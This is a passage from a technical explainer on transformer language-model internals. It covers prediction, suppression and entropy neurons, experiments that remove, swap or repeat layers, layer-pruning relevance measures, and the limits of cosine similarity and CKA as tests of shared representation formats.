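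The logit lens's KL divergence falls most steeply where prediction neurons become more common. Both measurements apply the final unembedding to earlier layers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If a neuron in layer 5 promotes years in a format that later layers translate, its direct effects will show nothing unusual. The classification is most reliable in the last layer, where only the normalisation comes between a neuron's output and the unembedding. The evidence that suppression neurons take over late in the model is therefore stronger than the evidence for where prediction neurons first appear.

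The sign of the skew can also mislead in newer models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a neuron's activation is either positive or close to zero. Llama and Qwen use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream together, and the product can be strongly negative. When it is, a neuron whose list has positive skew lowers the scores of those tokens instead of raising them. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) therefore combines the skew with the cosine between the neuron's two sets of input weights, which indicates the likely sign of its activation. Lad and colleagues describe a rule based on the skew alone, so their split between prediction and suppression neurons is less reliable for Llama and Qwen.

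Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron that suppresses years is far more active when the next token is a year than when it isn't. Their explanation is that the neuron fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and moderates the neurons that promote years. With many neurons promoting and suppressing tokens, each making somewhat different errors, their combined effect could be more accurate than that of any one neuron.

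Lad and colleagues tested this idea by training linear classifiers to predict, from the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons, whether the next token would end in "-ing". The contexts were 24 tokens long, and half ended in such a token. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions. This makes sense if they fire when "-ing" is likely. Classifiers that combined several neurons did better, and sometimes beat the model.

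The classifier only has to answer one yes-or-no question, while the model has to choose from its whole vocabulary, so it is not that surprising that the classifier does better. But the improvement from combining neurons suggests that they carry partly independent evidence. Testing whether the model's prediction depends on them would require switching them off.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also counts prediction and suppression neurons in models that run one block of layers several times. In most of these models, the neurons tend to be in a final block that runs only once. Ouro is an exception and has them in its repeated block. Because the classification depends only on the weights, those neurons have the same direct effects on every pass, including passes whose output goes back into the block instead of to the unembedding.

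### Adjusting confidence

Some neurons in the last layer have unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on which token scores highest. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 medium with the fifteenth-largest weights in the model and the most uniform effect across token scores. Training penalises large weights, so the neuron presumably does something useful. When they artificially increased its activation, the model's predictions became more spread out, while the correct token kept roughly the same rank. They called it an entropy neuron because entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is.

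The toy model's unused fourth coordinate shows how this can work. If another neuron in layer 2 writes 3 to it, the last vector becomes (0, 4, 0, 3) instead of (0, 4, 0, 0). The root mean square rises from 2 to 2.5, and the normalised vector becomes (0, 1.6, 0, 1.2). The probability of "Obama" falls from 0.79 to 0.71, even though the unembedding doesn't read the fourth coordinate.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 small has about a dozen directions, out of 768, that the unembedding nearly ignores. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. To test whether these neurons act through the normalisation, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average, first letting the normalisation adjust and then holding its scale fixed. Holding the scale fixed removed a large part of the replacement's effect for six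 entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

The normalisation accounts for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Ferrando and colleagues' decomposition of each score into 157 terms leaves out this mechanism because it treats the scale of the normalisation as fixed, so it assigns entropy neurons almost no role.

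Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small seems to work as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is strongest on repeated text, where the model's predictions become very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token sequences twice in a row and, on the second pass, kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, and by up to 20% in natural text with repeated phrases.

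Three attention heads about halfway up the model detect such repetitions. When the researchers disabled them, the neuron's activation dropped almost to its level on text that doesn't repeat. The last layer therefore sets the model's confidence partly from a signal from the middle layers.

Other neurons change confidence by adjusting the scores directly. When a language model is unsure, its predictions move towards the overall frequency of each token in its training text. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that control this shift, which they call token frequency neurons. One in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves predictions towards the overall frequencies by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. This makes sense if the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

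The length of a layer's output is a poor guide to its effect on the prediction. Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs grow longer with depth and are longest near the end in all sixteen models, and they take this as a sign that the last MLPs contribute more. In the toy model, however, layer 2's original update and the entropy neuron's output both have length 3, yet the first raises the probability of "Obama" from 0.40 to 0.79 and the second lowers it only to 0.71. The stream also tends to grow as layers add to it, so a late layer has to write a longer vector to change the stream's direction by the same amount. Comparing each output's length with the stream's would be fairer, and measuring the change in the prediction would be better still.

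### Does it matter if the embedding and unembedding share a matrix?

At h₀, the logit lens shows only the direct path from embedding to unembedding. In models that tie the two matrices, such as GPT-2, this path tends to return the current token. BLOOM and OPT 125M also tie their matrices, which may be why the lens returns the current token for so many of their layers. Tying alone can't explain this, since the lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, which is also tied. When the matrices are separate, as in Pythia, nothing built into the model makes the unembedding resemble the embedding.

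The late suppression neurons might also be a by-product of tying, if the last layers of a tied model had to remove the current token before the scores were usable. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by repeating their analysis on five untied Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The pattern was largely the same, so it can't depend on tying. Any differences between GPT-2 and Pythia would be hard to attribute to tying, because the models also differ in their training data, their handling of position and the order of attention and MLP.

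Whether a model ties its embedding and unembedding matrices doesn't predict how important its entropy neurons are either. The 80% figure holds for GPT-2 small, which is tied, and Llama2-7B, which isn't. The lower figure holds for both Gemma, which is tied, and Pythia, which isn't. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the stream during training, matters more. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout, and in the version trained with it, the unembedding's ten or so weakest directions were closer to having no effect on the output. Comparing two models that differ only in tying would be the right way to test its effect.

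### What the last vector has to carry

When GPT-2 small continues past "Hello world", later positions can attend to " world". In layer 12, they do so through keys and values computed from h₁₁ at that position, and only the unembedding reads h₁₂. Up to h₁₁, the vector at " world" therefore has to hold both an emerging prediction of the next token and any information about " world" that later positions might use. One participant in the discussion under *interpreting gpt* describes this as a trade-off between preserving the current token and producing the next. The trade-off ends at h₁₂, where only the prediction affects the loss.

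The pressure to preserve other information weakens before the last layer. Information that layer 9 writes at " world" can reach later positions through attention in layers 10, 11 and 12, but information that layer 11 writes there can reach them only through layer 12. This would fit the gradual drift and sharp final change that Belrose and colleagues measured.

Other information can remain in h₁₂ if it lies in directions that the unembedding ignores and doesn't disrupt the normalisation, because training only pushes the last layer to remove what would distort the scores. A dictionary trained on h₁₂ will use latents to represent this information if it has enough variance, because the dictionary's loss weights every direction equally. The other latents should mostly describe sets of possible next tokens, which is one reason to leave the last layer out of a dictionary shared with earlier layers.

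## What happens when layers are removed, reordered or repeated?

Researchers have removed and swapped layers in trained models, mostly without retraining. They have also run layers in parallel, repeated them, and replaced them with copies of other layers. These experiments directly measure how well a model tolerates each change. Their implications for whether layers share a format or an operation depend on which changes do the most damage.

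### Removing or swapping one layer

Removing layer 6 (zero-ablation) means setting its attention and MLP outputs to zero, so layer 7 receives the residual stream exactly as layer 5 left it. Swapping layers 6 and 7 means running layer 7 first. Lad and colleagues did both at every depth in four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, 12 to 48 layers) and four Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, 24 or 32 layers). They compared each altered model with the original on one million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset, measuring the KL divergence between the two predictions, how often the top tokens agreed, and the change in entropy.

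The altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and models with more layers tended to keep more. This range must exclude changes to the first layer, because removing or swapping that layer ruined the predictions. The models then spread their probability over a great many tokens.

Belrose and colleagues had earlier found much the same when they deleted layers. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised the perplexity. They note that in image recognition, ResNets, whose layers also add their outputs to a running vector, tolerate the deletion of most layers but depend heavily on the first. Similar networks without those additive connections don't tolerate deletion, so the tolerance probably has more to do with the connections than with language or attention.

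In Pythia, swapping the last two layers did about as much harm as disturbing the first layer, but GPT-2's predictions stayed largely the same. The swap puts the second-to-last layer directly before the unembedding, so no later layer can correct its output. Lad and colleagues suggest two reasons why GPT-2 is more robust in general. It was trained with dropout, which probably encourages redundancy, and its layers are smaller. GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B are about the same size, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia has 24, so removing one layer takes away about half as large a share of GPT-2 XL as of Pythia. Neither reason is specific to the last layer, so the models' different responses to the swap remain largely unexplained.

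In the middle of every model, swapping two layers did less harm than removing one. Lad and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that some of the layers' operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. But a simple approximation shows that small updates nearly commute anyway. Suppose two neighbouring layers add linear functions of the stream, given by the matrices A and B:

- normal order: h + Ah + Bh + BAh
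- swapped: h + Ah + Bh + ABh
- first layer removed: h + Bh

BAh is what the second layer computes from the first layer's contribution. Swapping the layers replaces BAh with ABh, while removing the first layer loses both Ah and BAh. If each layer changes a vector by a tenth of its length, swapping them changes the result by at most 2% of the original length, and removing the first changes it by about 10%. This is true even if the two layers do completely different things.

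The result is still informative, because a small change in the stream can greatly change the prediction. In the earlier Paris example, the prediction depends entirely on the BAh term, so swapping the layers is as bad as removing them. Swaps in real models have only mild effects, which suggests that predictions on ordinary text don't usually depend so heavily on one layer using the output of the layer just before it.

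Lad and colleagues also examined the outputs of swapped layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. A moved layer's attention and MLP outputs mostly stayed similar to those in its usual place. In the first half of the models, an MLP moved one place earlier also produced output similar to that of the MLP it replaced. In the second half, the MLPs kept producing their usual output, which was nearly at right angles to their neighbours' outputs. The models can therefore tolerate a swap between layers that make quite different contributions. Attention in the second half of Pythia was more sensitive to its position, so this tolerance doesn't have a single explanation even within one model.

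### Changing many middle layers together

A single swap gives each layer a slightly unusual input. *Transformer Layers as Painters* describes much larger changes to the 32-layer Llama2-7B and to BERT-Large, a 24-layer model from Google that reads text in both directions. In each test, the researchers kept the same number of layers unchanged at each end of the model and changed all the layers between them. They then widened this middle section until it covered nearly the whole model.

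For Llama2-7B, they used five benchmarks: science questions (ARC), common-sense completions (HellaSwag), ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande), word prediction (LAMBADA) and mathematical word problems (GSM8K). They scaled each score so that 0 was guessing and 1 was the intact model, and took the median. The variants rank as follows, from least to most damaging:

| Rank | Variant | What happens to the middle layers |
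|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looped parallel | All layers read the same input, their outputs are averaged, and the result goes through them again, for three passes |
| 2 | Random order | Each layer runs once, in a shuffled order (averaged over ten shuffles) |
| 3 | Reverse order | Each layer runs once, from last to first |
| 4 | Parallel | As in the first row, but with one pass |
| 5 | Skip | No middle layer runs |
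| 6 | Centre copies | Copies of the centre layer replace all of them |

In all but the last variant, performance declined gradually as more consecutive layers were changed. The two models' results aren't quite comparable, because the standard BERT evaluation includes some fine-tuning, which lets the model adapt to its new layer arrangement. When the researchers froze BERT and trained only an output layer, the looped parallel variant sometimes outperformed the unaltered model.

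Shuffling the middle layers randomly does less damage than reversing them, so their order matters. This makes sense, because a random shuffle keeps half of the pairs of layers in their original order on average, while reversing keeps none.

The parallel results are harder to interpret because of the averaging. If each of M layers reads h and adds its own update, the average of their outputs is

h + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)/M

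When ten layers run in parallel and their outputs are averaged, each contributes only a tenth of its update. This could explain why running layers in parallel does worse than running them in reverse order, which the researchers found curious. It could also explain why repeating the parallel layers helps. Three passes add up to roughly three tenths of the updates, and about ten passes would restore them fully. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers.

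Their own explanation is that some layers contribute only after others have supplied the right input. They compare the layers to painters working on one canvas, where the painter who adds wheels needs to see a car first. Both explanations may be partly right. Summing the updates in a single pass, instead of averaging them, would help to distinguish between the explanations.

When the same proportion of layers was skipped, Llama2-13B and Llama2-70B lost about as much performance as Llama2-7B. Mistral-7B closely resembled Llama2-7B across the variants, but Pythia-6.9B lost more performance, especially when layers were reordered. One pass of fine-tuning on ARC improved Llama2-7B's performance when fewer than 30% of its layers were skipped, but made it worse when more were skipped.

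### Copying and repeating layers

Replacing the middle layers of Llama2-7B with copies of the centre one, layer 16, quickly reduced performance to the level of guessing. This is the most direct of these tests of whether the middle layers perform the same operation. They clearly don't, since copies of layer 16 would otherwise have worked as well as the layers they replaced.

More surprisingly, the copies did worse than no middle layers at all. To investigate, the researchers compared the two variants with only a few central layers skipped or replaced. When Llama2-7B skipped five layers, the remaining states were related to each other much as in the intact model. With the copies, the residual stream drifted further away at each repetition.

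A rough calculation shows why this could happen. Five updates of length 1 at right angles to each other add up to a vector of length 2.2, but five in the same direction add up to length 5. A layer that writes nearly the same thing each time will therefore push the stream too far in that direction. So the copies' failure shows that the layers differ, but the extra damage compared with skipping doesn't measure how much, because a layer can be harmful when repeated five times and still resemble its neighbours fairly closely.

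Milder repetition has had mixed results. Running layers of Llama2-7B two or three times made it perform worse than the unaltered model. Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice before moving on to the next. In the later half of the models, this consistently lowered the entropy of the final prediction. Repeating layers at around 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark scores, including those of Qwen 2.5 on HellaSwag.

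Lower entropy means that a model is more confident, but not necessarily more accurate. In the toy model from the previous section, layer 2 raises the probability of "Obama" to 0.79, and adding the same update again raises it to 0.84. Repeating the update would also make a wrong prediction more confident. The benchmark gains are better evidence that late layers move predictions in a useful direction, but they concern a particular stretch near the end and provide little evidence about the middle layers.

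The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the fourth stage "residual calibration" instead of "residual sharpening". This seems a better name, since some neurons in the last layers spread predictions out instead of sharpening them. Repeating layers in a frozen model is a poor guide to what repetition could achieve in a model trained for it, where the layers can learn to use another pass.

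### What damage does and doesn't show

The damage from removing a layer can be larger or smaller than the layer's normal contribution. It is larger when later layers receive a stream unlike any in training. Zero-ablation removes everything a layer writes, including any constant it adds on every input, like the −2 for "the" in the earlier toy model. Later layers may depend on that constant. Replacing the output with its average would keep the constant and remove only the part that varies. Lad and colleagues chose zero-ablation for consistency with their swaps, so their figures combine the effects of removing the constant and removing the part that varies.

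Distribution shift matters most when the first layer is removed. Every later layer then receives a residual stream unlike any it was trained on, so the collapse in performance doesn't show that the first layer does more computation than the others. Lad and colleagues interpret the collapse similarly, saying that the rest of the network loses access to the immediate context and receives off-distribution inputs.

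The damage from removing a layer understates its importance when later layers make up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose layer 7 normally raises the coordinate for "Obama" from 0 to 4, and layer 8 tops it up to 4 whenever it is lower. Removing layer 7 does no damage because layer 8 replaces its contribution. Removing layer 8 does no damage either, since it normally has nothing to add. Testing one layer at a time would make both look irrelevant, even though removing both would destroy the prediction.

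Lad and colleagues suspect that redundancy of this kind explains much of the tolerance. In their view, the additive stream lets training form many shallow paths through the model that contribute to the same prediction, so losing any one does limited harm. Self-repair is consistent with this idea, but tolerance alone can't confirm it, because a layer whose output has little effect on most tokens would be just as easy to remove.

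Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that a layer's importance in Mistral-7B depends strongly on which other layers are present. They measured the accuracy lost by removing each layer, deleted the least important one, and then measured the others again. On MathInstruct, a set of mathematical text, layer 17 was only moderately important at first but became crucial once some later layers were gone. Other layers became less important. For example, removing layer 31 did less harm after layer 23 was gone, perhaps because layer 31 had been correcting something in layer 23's output.

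Because of these interactions, the effect of removing many layers is not the sum of the effects of removing each one, which matters when choosing layers to remove. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose eight of the 32 layers from the first set of measurements and removed them together, accuracy was 0.22. When they measured again after each removal, they removed different layers, and accuracy was 0.44.

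### Pruning and the dispute over relevance

Much of the interest in removing layers comes from pruning, which makes models smaller and faster. Two influential 2024 papers, *ShortGPT* by Men and colleagues and *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* by Gromov and colleagues, chose which layers to remove by how little they changed the stream. The usual score is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output, so a layer that leaves the vector's direction unchanged scores 0. According to Hinostroza and colleagues, Gromov's team found that when they began to remove low-scoring layers from Llama 2-70B, it kept its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but its performance on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell immediately. They concluded that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts.

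Hinostroza and colleagues argue that the score is a poor measure of a layer's relevance. They prove that a layer can have the lowest score in a model and still be essential, using a construction that is simple enough to work through. A model has to choose between two classes, and it compares the first two coordinates of a three-number vector. The first class is correct for every input. With particular numbers filled in, the layers do this:

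| | What it does | Resulting vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 | Adds 10 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 10) | 0.90 |
| Layer 2 | Adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 10) | 0.005 |
| Layer 3 | Adds ten times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 10 from the third | (11, 1, 0) | 0.89 |

The model correctly picks the first class, because 11 is greater than 1. Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, so the final vector is (0, 1, 0) and the model always picks the wrong class. Yet layer 2 has by far the lowest score. Layer 1 has the highest, even though it only writes a large number that layer 3 removes.

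A construction like this shows only that the problem is possible. To find out how common it is in trained models, Hinostroza and colleagues removed 28 middle layers, one at a time, from each of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo (another family of open models) and tested the results on ten datasets. Larger changes in the stream tended to go with larger losses of accuracy, but the correlation was moderate in Pythia (0.46, ignoring the sign) and weak in Mistral (0.23) and OLMo (0.15). The clearest failure was layer 16 of OLMo, which has a very low score even though removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average, and to chance on the harder ARC questions.

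They also report that cosine similarity misjudged a layer's rank in 93.8% of cases. With 28 layers, random ranks would be wrong 96.4% of the time, but the 93.8% figure overstates the problem because many layers have similar effects, so swapping two neighbouring ranks is a minor error. Larger errors occurred in 53.6% of cases. The correlations are a fairer summary, and they are still poor enough to make the score unreliable for judging what an individual layer contributes.

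They instead measure the loss of accuracy directly, as a share of the model's advantage over guessing. On a four-option test where guessing gives 25%, a model that drops from 75% to 50% without a layer has lost half its advantage, so the layer's relevance is 0.5. Relevance depends heavily on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowers the result by about 41% on MathInstruct but by 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming examples. Removing layer 23 of Mistral even improves the MathInstruct result by about 25%. However, accuracy on these two datasets measures only whether the model predicts the last token of each example, not whether it can solve a problem or write a program.

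The direct measure also leads to better pruning. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, which averages 70.0 on eight benchmarks when intact. When they pruned separately for each task, the average was 67.5 with the direct measure and 59.5 with cosine similarity. When they pruned once for all tasks, the averages were 65.0 and 60.1. The direct measure takes hours instead of minutes, and it is sensitive to the text used to choose the layers. With ordinary web text, its average fell to 50.2, well below that of cosine similarity.

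They then repeated the comparison between tasks on Llama-3-8B. Choosing layers by cosine similarity gave a pattern like the one Gromov's team had reported. With the direct measure, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers, and removing two layers barely reduced accuracy on GSM8K. So the earlier drop came partly from removing the wrong layers. Remeasuring after each removal may also explain part of the improvement, since accuracy on HellaSwag also fell less abruptly when they remeasured cosine similarity after each removal.

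Removing a layer and measuring the change in the model's performance gives the effect of the removal directly. But this method has all the limitations of ablation, including self-repair, where later layers compensate for the missing one, and unfamiliar inputs, where later layers receive activations unlike those they were trained on. It shows which layers a user can delete for a given task, but not what those layers compute.

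Training after pruning makes the differences even harder to see. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers and then fine-tuned it, the method of choosing the layers hardly mattered, and even a random choice was competitive. When they removed half the layers, the method did matter. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, choosing layers by the direct measure led to a score of 42.2, compared with 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random removal. The results for a quarter of the layers show how readily training can reorganise a model, so they are weak evidence about what each layer did in the original model.

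### Arithmetic, reasoning and longer answers

In most of the variants tested in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, performance fell more on the math benchmark GSM8K than on the other benchmarks. When layers ran in parallel, GSM8K was the only one of the five on which performance didn't degrade gracefully. The researchers conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than tasks that mainly require understanding what a text is about.

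One of the paper's examples suggests that the calculation itself is fragile. Asked for the total cost of three sets of clothes, the parallel version of Llama2-7B set up the multiplications correctly but got wrong answers, giving 3 × 42 as 142 instead of 126, for instance. This fits the idea that arithmetic needs several steps in a fixed order within one pass through the model. But it is a single example, and GSM8K scores also fell steeply when layers were skipped, so the problem isn't specific to order.

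GSM8K might be more sensitive for a simpler reason. The model has to write out a whole solution, and each token it writes becomes part of its later input. On HellaSwag, it only has to give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong ones. If a damaged model chose the same token as the intact one 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, only 36% of its 20-token answers would fully match the intact model's. Not every difference would spoil the solution, but one wrong digit can. Lad and colleagues' measurements avoid this problem because the model always predicts the next token of a text it didn't write.

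In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and late layers also lowered scores substantially.

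Song and colleagues attribute the difference to multi-step reasoning and coherence over longer text. Some of it could also come from damaged models failing to state their answer in the expected form. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from how the models answered. Most layers may therefore be dispensable only on tests that don't require the model to write anything.

The length of the answer probably doesn't fully explain the damage on mathematical problems, because that damage is concentrated in particular layers. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tested the models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder problems. The most damaging removals were layer 23 in Qwen and layer 15 or 18 in Llama, counting from 0. The worst removals lowered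 accuracy by 60–80% relative to the original model, while on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the largest drops were only 10–30%.

Qwen2.5-7B could still write fluent text without layer 23, so testing it on ordinary text might not reveal that it can no longer do mathematics. Nepal and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis of one long prompt per task, that token clustering changes sharply around the critical layers. They suggest that these layers relate different types of tokens, such as numbers and operators, but a removal experiment can't establish this.

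Training a model to write out long chains of intermediate steps doesn't seem to change which layers it depends on most. Nepal and colleagues tested four versions of each model: the original, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model (distillation), and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training for reasoning improved the scores, but the same layers were critical in all four versions.

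Song and colleagues found a less tidy pattern on GSM8K. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model that can reason at length before answering, accuracy fell sharply without layer 6, 23 or 35, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points. Removing layers generally did less damage when the model's reasoning mode was on. In Llama-3.1-8B and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the damage was worst in the early and middle layers. Reasoning therefore seems to depend on a few particular layers, whose positions vary between models. This doesn't fit well with Song and colleagues' broader conclusion that it depends on middle and deep layers.

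They also traced the effect of layer 35 to a few attention heads, some of which lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points when removed, and called them reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the last layer of Qwen3-8B, so no later layer or position can read its output directly. The heads may be essential for choosing the right token at some point in the solution, which the model then reads as input. In that case, removing them would prevent a correct answer even if the reasoning happens elsewhere.

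The comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version gives some further support to Nepal's result. Song and colleagues replaced the matrix that attention uses to write to the stream in the distilled model with the original model's version, one layer at a time. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most 6 percentage points, and the drops were mostly in early and middle layers. When they replaced the matrices cumulatively, the first few replacements lowered accuracy by as much as 40 points. The two models' layers are evidently similar enough to exchange one such matrix at a time, but the small differences add up when several are exchanged.

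## Do the middle layers share one representation format?

If middle layers still work after being swapped, they can probably use each other's outputs, which suggests a shared format. Comparing the vectors at different layers is a more direct test, but the usual similarity measures can be high when the format has changed and low when it hasn't.

### What the similarity measures ignore

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Angular distance is the angle between the vectors divided by 180 degrees, so it runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a right angle. Both measures ignore the vectors' lengths. Researchers normally compare each token's vector at one layer with the same token's vector at another, then average over many tokens. *Group-SAE*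 (2024) uses average angular distance to decide which layers should share a dictionary, so the measure's weaknesses affect that choice.

One weakness of these similarity measures is that each layer adds its update to the vector already in the stream. Suppose the vector before a layer is (3, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1). The update is at right angles to the existing vector, but the cosine between (3, 0) and (3, 1) is still 0.95, and the angular distance (the angle divided by π) is only 0.10. Most of this similarity comes from what the stream carried over.

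Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compares whole sets of vectors. Let X be a table with one row for each token's vector at one layer, and Y the same for another layer. After subtracting the average row from each table,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is equivalent to taking the dot product of every pair of tokens at each layer and comparing the two sets of results. CKA is 1 when the tokens have the same relations to each other at both layers, apart from overall scale. It therefore ignores any rotation of the stream, even one that gives every feature a new direction.

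Testing a linear probe across layers comes closer to the definition of a shared format. A linear probe is a linear classifier (or a linear regression, for a numerical property) that predicts some property from a vector. Researchers train the probe at one layer and apply it unchanged at another. If it still works, the direction it uses probably means much the same thing at both layers.

The three methods can disagree badly. In these toy cases, each token's content is a coordinate that is either 1 or −1, and the probe learned to read that coordinate at the earlier layer:

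| What happens between the layers | Average cosine | CKA | Old probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vector turns by 90 degrees in the same plane | 0 | 1 | Fails |
| All vectors share a large constant part, and their content moves to another coordinate: (10, ±1, 0) becomes (10, 0, ±1) | 0.99 | 1 | Fails |
| One token in 101 has a constant vector of length 100, and the others' content moves to a new coordinate with unrelated values | 0.01 | 0.9999 | Fails |
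| The content stays in place, and a layer adds unrelated content five times as large in another coordinate | 0.20 | 0.04 | Works |

In the second case, the shared mean keeps the cosine high although all the content has moved. CKA subtracts the mean, but it still doesn't detect the change because the content has only rotated. In the third case, one very large token vector dominates CKA, which would otherwise be 0. That token gets only 1/101 of the weight in the average cosine. The format stays the same only in the last case, where both measures are low.

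In real models, a few dimensions of the stream can have very high variance, and the first token of a text often has very large activations. Outliers can also distort measures based on each point's nearest neighbours. According to *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), a single outlier can become a near neighbour of a large share of the other points and displace their true neighbours.

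CKA is also too high when the sample contains few tokens compared with the number of dimensions. For example, two unrelated sets of 100 random 768-dimensional vectors have a CKA of about 0.88. With 10,000 vectors in each set, it falls to about 0.07. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias.

### Blocks of similar layers

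Lad and colleagues computed CKA between the outputs of every pair of layers. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, the layers form blocks, with high similarity inside each block and lower similarity between blocks. Other models showed a similar pattern. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that adjacent layers share a "computation motif", but CKA compares the layers' outputs, not the functions that produced them. High CKA also doesn't establish that a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer within a block.

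*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traced such blocks in image networks to a few images with much larger activations than the rest. The same images dominated every layer in a block, and networks without blocks had no such images. In language models, the first token is an obvious candidate for the same role. Computing the CKA map with and without that token would show how much of the block structure depends on it.

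*Transformer Layers as Painters* uses average cosine similarity instead, which is less affected by a single extreme token. Counting from 0, the 40 layers of Llama2-13B fall into four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a long middle group, and the last one or two layers. Llama2-7B has a similar structure, with two layers at each end outside the middle group. Similarity is high across the middle group, so even the fourth layer from the bottom resembles the fourth from the top.

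Simple carry-over can't easily explain the similarity between those two layers, which are 25 layers apart in a 32-layer model. If each of 25 layers added a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the cosine with the original vector (3, 0) would fall to 0.51. So either the middle layers change the stream less than this, or a large component shared by all tokens keeps the average cosine high. Subtracting each layer's mean before computing the cosines would help distinguish these explanations.

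The researchers are rightly cautious about high cosines, which they say "may suggest" a shared space. They consider low similarity better evidence that the spaces differ. But low similarity is ambiguous too, because a layer can add a lot of new content while leaving the old content in place, as in the last row of the table.

They find it more convincing that the similarity map for Llama2-7B lines up with the damage from skipping and switching layers. This adds some evidence because the damage depends on what later layers can read. But the two results aren't fully independent. A layer that barely changes the stream will have an output similar to its input, and removing it will often do little harm, whatever format the stream uses.

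### Why deep neighbours look alike

Neighbouring layers tend to become more similar with depth. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), the pruning paper by Gromov and colleagues, measured angular distances in seven models on 10,000 samples of web text. The smallest distances were between deeper layers, but blocks of layers that included the last one had some of the largest. *DepthBench* (2026) describes the same trend, citing more recent work, and says the trend suggests that many layers refine the residual stream only slightly.

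Growth of the stream could produce this trend even if every layer added an update of the same length. In the toy example, an update of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length 3 gave a cosine of 0.95. If the stream has length 5, a right-angled update of length 1 gives a cosine of 0.98. In real models, the effect depends on whether the layers' updates grow as fast as the stream.

A comparison in *Mix-LN* (2024) fits this explanation. Llama2-7B normalises only the copy of the stream that each layer reads, so the stream itself can keep growing. Its neighbouring layers become more similar with depth, and the angular distances between them are extremely small from layer 20 to layer 30. BERT-Large normalises the stream itself after every addition, which prevents this growth, and its neighbouring layers are more similar in the first half of the model than in the second. The two models also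 differ in their training and in whether they read text in both directions, so normalisation may not be the only cause.

A map of angular distances is therefore good for finding where the stream changes most in relative terms, but much less informative about whether an individual feature keeps its direction.

### Applying a probe at another layer

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest test of whether a feature keeps its direction across layers. The researchers had Gemma-3-27B, a 62-layer model from Google, choose between two tasks at a time, and used its choices to score how much it preferred each task. They then trained linear probes at 20 layers, from layer 2 to layer 59, to predict these scores from the vector at the end of the user's message.

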